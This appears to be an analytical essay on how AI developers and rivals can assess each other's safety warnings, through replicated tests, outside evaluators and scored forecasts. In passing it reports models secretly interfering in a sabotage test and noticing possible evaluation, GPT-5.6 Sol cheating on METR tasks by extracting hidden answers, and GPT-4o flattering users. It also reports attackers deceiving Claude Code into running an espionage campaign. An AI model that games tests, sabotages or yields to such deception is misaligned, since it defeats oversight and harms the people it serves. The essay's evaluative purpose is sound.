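Details of the set-up can also change the result. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A rival that substitutes its own model's name, tools and instructions therefore runs a slightly different experiment. Behaviour may also change when a model identifies a scenario as a possible test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a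 difference too small to show an effect.

How far a clean result should reassure the developer depends on how many real problems the test would catch. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that its model has the problem, and the test would catch it 95 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 5 percent. If the test would catch it only 60 percent of the time, the chance is still 29 percent. (Both figures assume that the test never finds a problem that isn't there.)

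The developer can improve on this by first running its copy of the test on the model in which the warner saw the problem. If the problem appears there but not in the developer's own model, the copy can detect it, and the clean result is evidence that the developer's model doesn't have it. If the problem appears in neither model, either the copy is faulty or the original claim was wrong, and the developer should ask the warner for the code. The developer can't run this check without access to the warner's model, which most companies didn't have for Mythos Preview in April.

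Before seeing any results, the developer should also decide how many runs and variations to try, so that its engineers cannot stop at the first run that doesn't show the problem.

If the company issuing a warning publishes its test scenarios, rivals can check the finding, but they can also train on the scenarios until their models pass, after which the tests no longer reveal problems. Private scenarios stay useful for longer, but rivals have to take the company's word for the result. The company could publish half of its scenarios and give the other half to someone whom it and its rivals both trust.

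## Whose confirmation should count?

If a competitor cannot repeat a test because the model is secret or the scenarios are private, it may have to rely on a third-party evaluator to test the claim. Governments, nonprofits, security companies and a panel of cryptographers all did this in 2026. Some of their reports could have changed a sceptical competitor's mind, but others offered little evidence.

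### What makes an evaluator informative

An evaluator that runs its own tests can find things the company missed or left out, while one that only reads the company's report can catch little more than bad reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and said so openly.

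The evaluator also needs enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

If the company that issued the warning can veto publication of an evaluator's report, a rival should worry about the reports it never sees. Suppose an evaluator confirms a danger in 90 percent of cases where it is real and 10 percent where it is not, and the rival starts at even odds. One confirmation raises the probability that the danger is real to 90 percent. Now suppose the company privately hires three such evaluators and publishes only a report that agrees with its warning. At least one will agree in 99.9 percent of cases when the danger is real, but also in 27 percent when it is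 not, so the published confirmation raises the probability only to 79 percent, even if the evaluator who wrote it was honest.

An evaluator should have no stake in the result and should test competing models on the same scale. Without a common scale, a rival may accept that the warning company's model is dangerous and still not know whether its own is.

Even a good evaluator may be unable to give a firm answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in human working time, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A company could have picked whichever figure suited its marketing,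 but METR considered none of them robust.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that report. METR said they had not changed its conclusions. But it also said OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### The British tests of Mythos

The best outside check on a company's warning so far came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It tested Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic announcing that the model was too dangerous for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

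In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each task tests a single skill, and a real attacker has to combine dozens.

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling it completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

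With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 percent, so the result shows that Mythos could take over such a network but not how reliably. The average number of steps completed is more useful for comparing models because it also reflects progress in failed attempts.

AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no defenders and few of the usual security tools. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is weak evidence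 about its skill with industrial equipment.

In the institute's later tests, a competitor's model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos on expert tasks. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent, Mythos 68.6 percent and GPT-5.4 52.4 percent. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

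The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the newer version had improved, because two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos did not clearly differ. Even if OpenAI's managers had doubted everything Anthropic said, they could have learned from a neutral source that their own model had much the same ability.

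### Which claims did the tests confirm?

AISI confirmed some of Anthropic's claims, including that Mythos was a step up from earlier models and could find and exploit weaknesses without human help. It did not check the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic said Mythos had found in real software, which would have required examining the flaws themselves. It also did not test whether withholding the model from the public was the right response.

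The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos, which covered some of what AISI left out. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code. It found flaws in a part of Google's Chromium browser where earlier models had produced only false alarms. But XBOW rated it "mediocre" at judging whether a command was safe, and thought a GPT-5.5 agent given more time would often achieve as much for less money. XBOW sells automated hacking tests and builds on other companies' models, so its recommendation to use several models together suits its business. Its findings still support Anthropic's claim about ability better than they support the idea that Mythos was far ahead of every other model.

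Yann LeCun dismissed the drama over Mythos as self-deluded nonsense. Sceptics could point to an experiment in which AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap models the relevant passages of code from flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The models recovered much of the same analysis. If a model that anyone can download can spot the flaws, withholding Mythos seems to protect nobody.

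However, the experiment left out the hardest part of a real attacker's job, which is finding the flawed code among millions of lines. Giving a model the relevant code does most of that searching for it. AISLE had shown that recognising a flaw takes less ability than Anthropic's announcement implied, but not that a small model could find the flaw unaided, let alone chain together the steps of an attack across a network. AISI had tested several models on such an attack under the same conditions, and none before Mythos had completed it.

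LeCun was therefore wrong if he meant that the new ability was imaginary, but he had a stronger case if he meant that Anthropic had exaggerated how special its model was, since GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. That offers a rival little reassurance, because a danger is harder to contain when two companies can produce it, not just one.

By December AISI could say more about defended networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking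 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, a set-up error had given it a head start, and no security team was watching. The April caveat is now weaker, but it still applies to networks that people are monitoring.

### A correct result and a false alarm

In November 2026 a panel of cryptographers accepted a striking result from Anthropic about lattice cryptography, but told almost everyone not to worry about it. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting these methods because a future quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra structure to run faster.

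The result was a quantum method for solving some problems on structured lattices far faster than experts had thought possible. It came from an internal research version of Claude, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Anthropic gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on November 16, two weeks before publication, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared alongside the papers.

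The finding is about how the work of an attack grows as the lattice grows. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the number of operations is roughly

$$n^{c \log_2 n} = 2^{c (\log_2 n)^2}$$

where *c* is a constant. Experts had assumed that doubling *n* would roughly double the exponent of 2. Under the new attack, going from 256 to 512 raises it only from 64*c* to 81*c*, or 27 percent. For a mathematician this is a big change, because larger lattices buy much less safety than people believed.

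But ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use *n* = 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the threat to them depends on the size of *c*. If *c* were 1, the attack would take 2<sup>64</sup> operations, which might be alarming. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. That estimate implies that *c* is above 15 and that the new attack is vastly slower than those already known, which are already infeasible.

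The panel therefore advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because delay would leave them with older systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily. It also expected somebody to improve the attack soon, so it recommended using the highest security level each application can support and standardising alternatives that do not depend on lattices with this structure. Ryan (2026), writing for Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake in a hurried change was the greater risk.

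Anthropic had not exaggerated. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company itself said there was no real-world risk to today's security. The false alarm came from social media, where people spread rumours during the two weeks in which cryptographers were studying the results in private. One rumour was that an AI had broken RSA, a widely used older method that the papers did not concern. Showing evidence to a few experts first is responsible, but it also gives other people time to speculate that the results are worse than they are.

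An expert confirms a result by checking a proof or repeating a test. Confirming a warning also requires working out what the result would do to systems people use, how soon, and whether the proposed precaution would do more good than harm. The panel treated these as separate judgements, and a reader who takes "cryptographers accept Anthropic's finding" to mean "cryptographers say encryption is in danger" confuses them.

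The two can also coincide. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic used Mythos to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public disclosure. They had had time to consider the attack, as the newsletter qtonicquantum points out, because Anthropic had shared it with them in June. By withdrawing their own scheme, they confirmed both that the attack was correct and that it mattered.

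A harder case followed within days. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly said that their unreleased models had found other cryptographic weaknesses, which the companies were keeping private, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They still recommended a faster move to new encryption (Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Amazon, Apple and other competitors joined America's National Security Agency in urging the same, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary (2026)).

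Agreement between rivals deserves some weight here because the precaution requires time and money from all of them and gives none an advantage. The reassurance deserves less weight because both labs would suffer if the public panicked about the weaknesses their models had found. Until the labs publish those weaknesses, no panel can assess them as CIRG assessed the lattice papers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

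In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR on October 15. The six team members had company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

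A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an outside check. Apollo and Transluce described their terms in more detail.

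| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six people | Limited to agreed subjects, for six people over four months | Selected models and tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
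| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. When companies release new models every month or two, even a short delay may mean the report describes a model customers no longer use.

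Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This protection is useful because readers will know where to look, although they won't learn what the employee said.

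In September, Altman promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

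To OpenAI's credit, it let assessors in voluntarily and chose credible critics. Transluce's full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot for these reasons but insists that it breaks Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. A rival can use what these assessors find, but it should treat a clean report as covering only what they could see.

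METR's access to Anthropic's private risk report let it make a correction that an outsider without the report could not have made. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

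METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

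Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, particularly for a company that wants everyone to slow down, but it means Anthropic must hide the evidence from the companies it most needs to convince. An evaluator with full access can give those companies a conclusion instead, which they will believe only as far as they trust the evaluator.

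### What the evaluators want

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against trusting METR very far. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. METR also has few staff for the job, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

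METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it accepts free use of the models. It does not need the money, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold suggests that its staff are willing to contradict their friends at the company.

A competitor that suspects Anthropic of exaggerating has a different worry: METR's staff may share Anthropic's fears, much as Karpf says of the AI safety community as a whole, and a finding that research has doubled in speed supports Amodei's call to slow down. The best answer is that METR also publishes reassuring results. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not automate AI research, although it could have used the 270-hour estimate to frighten people.

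Some evaluators sell remedies for the risks they report. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested American and Chinese models as attackers, and its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the United States must speed up its development of AI for both attack and defence. The firm is a large defence contractor, so it would profit if the country followed that advice. Its measurements may still be sound, and a rival can separate them from the recommendation. The short sellers who were right about St. Jude's heart devices also had a financial interest in their claims.

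Governments can have an interest in the results too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI.

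DeepSeek's supporters could fairly object that CAISI, as a US government body, is not neutral. It chose which models to compare and which weaknesses to measure, and its minister had wanted this answer. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a sceptic could repeat the tests without either government's permission. A gap between 94 and 8 percent is also too wide to blame on a slightly unfair choice of questions. The tests are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but poor evidence for Lutnick's broader advice, which depends on matters such as price, privacy and trust in American suppliers.

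The British institute has less reason to favour American companies over Chinese ones, though its government is an American ally and seeks investment from AI firms. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that a downloadable Chinese model had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulations, though neither completed the hardest one. The result partly supports Anthropic's warnings about open models, but it also contradicts any suggestion that Chinese developers are far behind, which an evaluator trying to flatter American labs would have preferred to avoid.

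AISI also depends on those labs for early access. OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and AISI as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so a company that disliked AISI's results could stop providing that access. AISI has reported on its own conduct, which offers some reassurance. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it suspended its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening that access and adding live monitoring.

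## How accurate have AI companies' earlier warnings been?

Outside evaluators can only test models that already exist, so a rival judging a company's forecast about future models has to look at how the company's earlier forecasts turned out. The public statements are easy to find but harder to score, because most of the best-known warnings gave no date and named no outcome that would have proved them wrong.

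### How to score a record

Scoring a warning starts with the company's original statement, because people who repeat a warning often drop its conditions. The scorer records what the company said would happen, by when, and what would show that the warning was wrong. Nothing could show that "AI could be misused" is wrong, so that warning earns no credit when somebody misuses AI.

Anyone scoring a company's warnings also has to count the suspected dangers it did not warn about. Suppose a company has faced 30 suspected dangers, of which 10 turned out to be real.

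| | Danger was real | Danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Company warned | 8 | 6 |
| Company stayed silent | 2 | 14 |

It warned in 80 percent of the dangerous cases and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{8/10}{6/20} = \frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx 2.7$$

By Bayes' rule, a rival that had put the chance of a new danger at 10 percent should raise its estimate to about 23 percent when this company warns of the danger.

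The share of warnings that came true, here 8 of 14 (57 percent), is a poor measure of the company's judgement because it depends on how many harmless cases there were. If there had been 200 harmless cases and the company had still warned about 30 percent of them, only 8 of its 68 warnings (12 percent) would have come true, although its judgement would have been equally good.

Thirty cases wouldn't settle much either, and no AI company has 30 dated warnings that anyone can score. With 30, the standard 95 percent interval for this ratio would run from about 1.3, which is nearly uninformative, to 5.6.

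### GPT-2 and fake text

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and released a much smaller one. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It gave no dates or probabilities for these, and said it was not sure withholding the model was the right decision. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on that decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

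OpenAI promised to revisit the question in six months. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In a study by researchers at Cornell, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI released the full model in November. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

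Two other companies had given the same warning by withholding models. Hugging Face decided in May 2019 not to release its large conversational version of GPT-2, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Neither warning was very independent, since OpenAI had already made the argument and Hugging Face had explicitly adopted a similar approach.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. The model was good enough to fool readers, but no wave of misuse followed, even after anyone could download it. The warning was right about language models in general, because people have since used later models for all four purposes it described. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in particular, and a company's warning can hardly be proved wrong if misuse of any later model counts in its favour.

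Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before they left to found Anthropic, so a rival assessing the past warnings of Anthropic's leaders should count this false alarm as theirs as well as OpenAI's.

### Biology within two to three years

Before Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply specialist knowledge that is needed for a biological attack but not available in textbooks or on Google. AI systems at the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned of a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

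The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version of the forecast without the condition about guardrails. Even that version was about what AI would be able to do, so the absence of an attack does not refute it, though someone who remembers only that version might count each year without an attack against the forecaster.

The deadline passed in July 2026, and the evidence is incomplete. Models had gained the knowledge, as Grok 4's virology scores had shown a year earlier. The condition about guardrails also mattered, because by then at least one capable model had very weak ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was a few months behind the best American models on biology tasks and refused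 none of the tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

However, answering questions is easier than growing a virus. Amodei claimed that AI could supply *all* the missing pieces. Researchers could test that by having novices attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, some with a model without safeguards and some with only the internet. If the novices with the model did no better, he was wrong about the date. Until a trial like that covers the models of mid-2026, the fairest score is "undecided", though the evidence leans toward his claim.

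Amodei also told the senators, much more briefly, that he feared misuse "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, and that warning came true sooner.

### The espionage report and LeCun's charge

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

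The attackers told Claude that they were testing defences for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude searched networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. Claude's reports also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

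Anthropic predicted that many more attackers would use these techniques, including groups with less skill and money. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation in response. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

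LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. The report named no victims and included no network addresses or file signatures that other defenders could have searched for, so outsiders had to take most of it on trust. It also recommended using Claude for defence. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. The attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

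But the report offers little support for the case against open models. The attackers fooled a closed model made by Anthropic, which advertises its safety, and used it for days or weeks before the company stopped them. If anything, this weakened the argument that closed models are safer. The report recommends shared threat information, better detection and stronger safeguards, and doesn't propose any law. LeCun also had a stake in open models, since AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is open-source, according to TechCentral.ie.

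Google's assessment was calmer. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported in November 2025 that a Google research paper had found existing AI attack tools not very successful and still in a testing phase. For most of the following year, that assessment looked more accurate. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials were still saying much the same on November 3.

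The evidence changed three weeks later, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, though it published no figures. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave the agent only basic instructions. The agent found and exploited a common type of website flaw in 90 minutes.

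The NCSC also judged that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. This counts against anyone who predicted unheard-of methods, but not against the espionage report, which had said that the attackers relied on common open-source tools and that the danger came from running them automatically. Anthropic's prediction therefore counts as correct, although it set no deadline and would have been judged not yet fulfilled on November 3.

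The NCSC, which does not sell AI models, had made a similar forecast in 2025. It wrote that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest updates. In British intelligence reports, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent. This forecast is much easier to score because it includes a date, a direction, a mechanism and a confidence level.

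### How soon would others match Mythos?

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, predicted that other companies would release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That means between October 2026 and October 2027.

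Whether Graham was right depends on what counts as similar. Within a month, GPT-5.5 could take over the British institute's simulated company network about as often, so by that measure his estimate was at least five months too long. He should perhaps have known better, because Axios learned the same day that OpenAI was already finalising a comparable model.

GPT-5.5 had not yet matched Mythos at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos,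 or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. A developer that kept to the old trend would have reached Mythos's level in about November 2026, within Graham's window.

Open models need a separate score because nobody can restrict them. In the summer a security firm said that GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos. Fortune (2026) pointed out that GLM-5.2 seemed only to spot many of the same flaws, as several other public models could, and that there was no sign it could chain them into attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for the best open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On October 16 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. That dates the equivalent frontier model to between mid-March and mid-April, a range that includes the Mythos announcement, so the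 estimate doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos. By December, eight months after that announcement, AISI had found an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos's June successor. This was well within the forecast.

Graham's forecast was about right for open models, but OpenAI moved faster than he predicted. That error counts against a rival's suspicion of fear-mongering, because it made the threat sound more distant than it was. A company trying to frighten people would have said that the danger was weeks away. But the error also made Anthropic's lead sound longer, which would suit a company trying to impress customers.

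### What the scores add up to

Strict and generous scorers reach quite different conclusions about the accuracy of the same warnings. Strict scorers check a warning only against the system and date the warner named, while generous ones also accept later systems and partial matches.

| Warning | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | False alarm | Right about later models |
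| Amodei on biology, 2023 | Undecided | Right about knowledge |
| Anthropic on the spread of AI-run attacks, 2025 | Right, though with no deadline | Right |
| Anthropic on rivals matching Mythos, 2026 | Too slow for OpenAI | Right for open models |

The generous column has no failures, which is a good reason to distrust it. Even the strict column can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out cases where the companies gave no warning. They have released dozens of models without calling them too dangerous for the public, and most of those releases passed without disaster. Counting those releases would make the false-alarm rate look far lower than it does in a list of famous warnings.

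The companies have also missed real problems. xAI gave no warning before Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users heavily and even endorsed their harmful ideas. The company admitted that its pre-release tests had not measured this behaviour. Both failures occurred in ordinary products, which suggests that a company can be alert to catastrophes and still overlook current problems in its own chatbot.

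### When nothing happens

A determined sceptic would say that the record looks like a sales cycle. A company announces a model too dangerous to release, the press repeats the claim, and within months the public has that model or one like it. No disaster follows, and the company says the same about its next model. OpenAI made GPT-2 available for download nine months after withholding it. Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards to the public two months after restricting Mythos Preview, and by then GPT-5.5 had already come out without causing a catastrophe.

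Sceptics can also cite curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Epoch AI reports that Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

This account fits GPT-2 well but Mythos less well. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. Some of that increase may be due to the credits Anthropic gave participants to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. But Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws and concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just "hype".

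Anthropic's defenders can also reply that precautions prevent the harm that would have proved a warning right. If software makers fix the flaws before attackers find them, the lack of attacks doesn't show that the warning was false. There is evidence that software makers did fix flaws in this case. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system found on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month that autumn.

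A company's claim that its precautions prevented harm can't be tested if it would count an attack as proof of the danger and the absence of one as proof that the precautions worked. To make the claim testable, the company has to say in advance what should happen where nobody takes the precaution, or after it ends. For GPT-2, the precaution ended in November 2019 and the harm still didn't come, so the precaution can't explain its absence. For Mythos, organisations that did not patch should suffer more than those that did. The attacks the NCSC saw did exploit weaknesses that victims should have fixed, but these were old and already known, so the attacks are better evidence for patching in general than for withholding Mythos.

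Warnings about biological attacks are harder to check because the predicted attacks would be rare. If a company puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 5 percent a year, its estimate implies a 60 percent chance of no attack in ten years, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the estimate. A rival would learn much more from earlier signs, such as the results of laboratory trials with novices or attempted misuse that the safeguards blocked.

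### When a good record is a trap

*A Theory of Credibility*, a 1985 paper by the economist Joel Sobel, explains why a rival should not trust even a perfect record completely. In his model, a receiver relies on a sender who may be a friend, with the same aims, or an enemy, with opposite ones. They meet repeatedly, the stakes vary, and the receiver learns after each meeting whether the message was true. The receiver never again believes an enemy who lies, so an enemy has a reason to tell the truth when little is at stake and wait to lie until the stakes are high.

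Suppose an enemy would gain $1 million by lying today or $10 million by lying next year. If it can wait, it will tell the truth today. A friend would also tell the truth, so the receiver can't tell from today's message which one it is dealing with. The receiver learns something only if an enemy would sometimes have lied. If the receiver starts 60 percent sure that the sender is a friend, and an enemy would lie half the time, one true message raises the receiver's confidence to 75 percent and two raise it to 86 percent. That leaves a 14 percent chance that the sender is an enemy, which may now have its best opportunity to lie.

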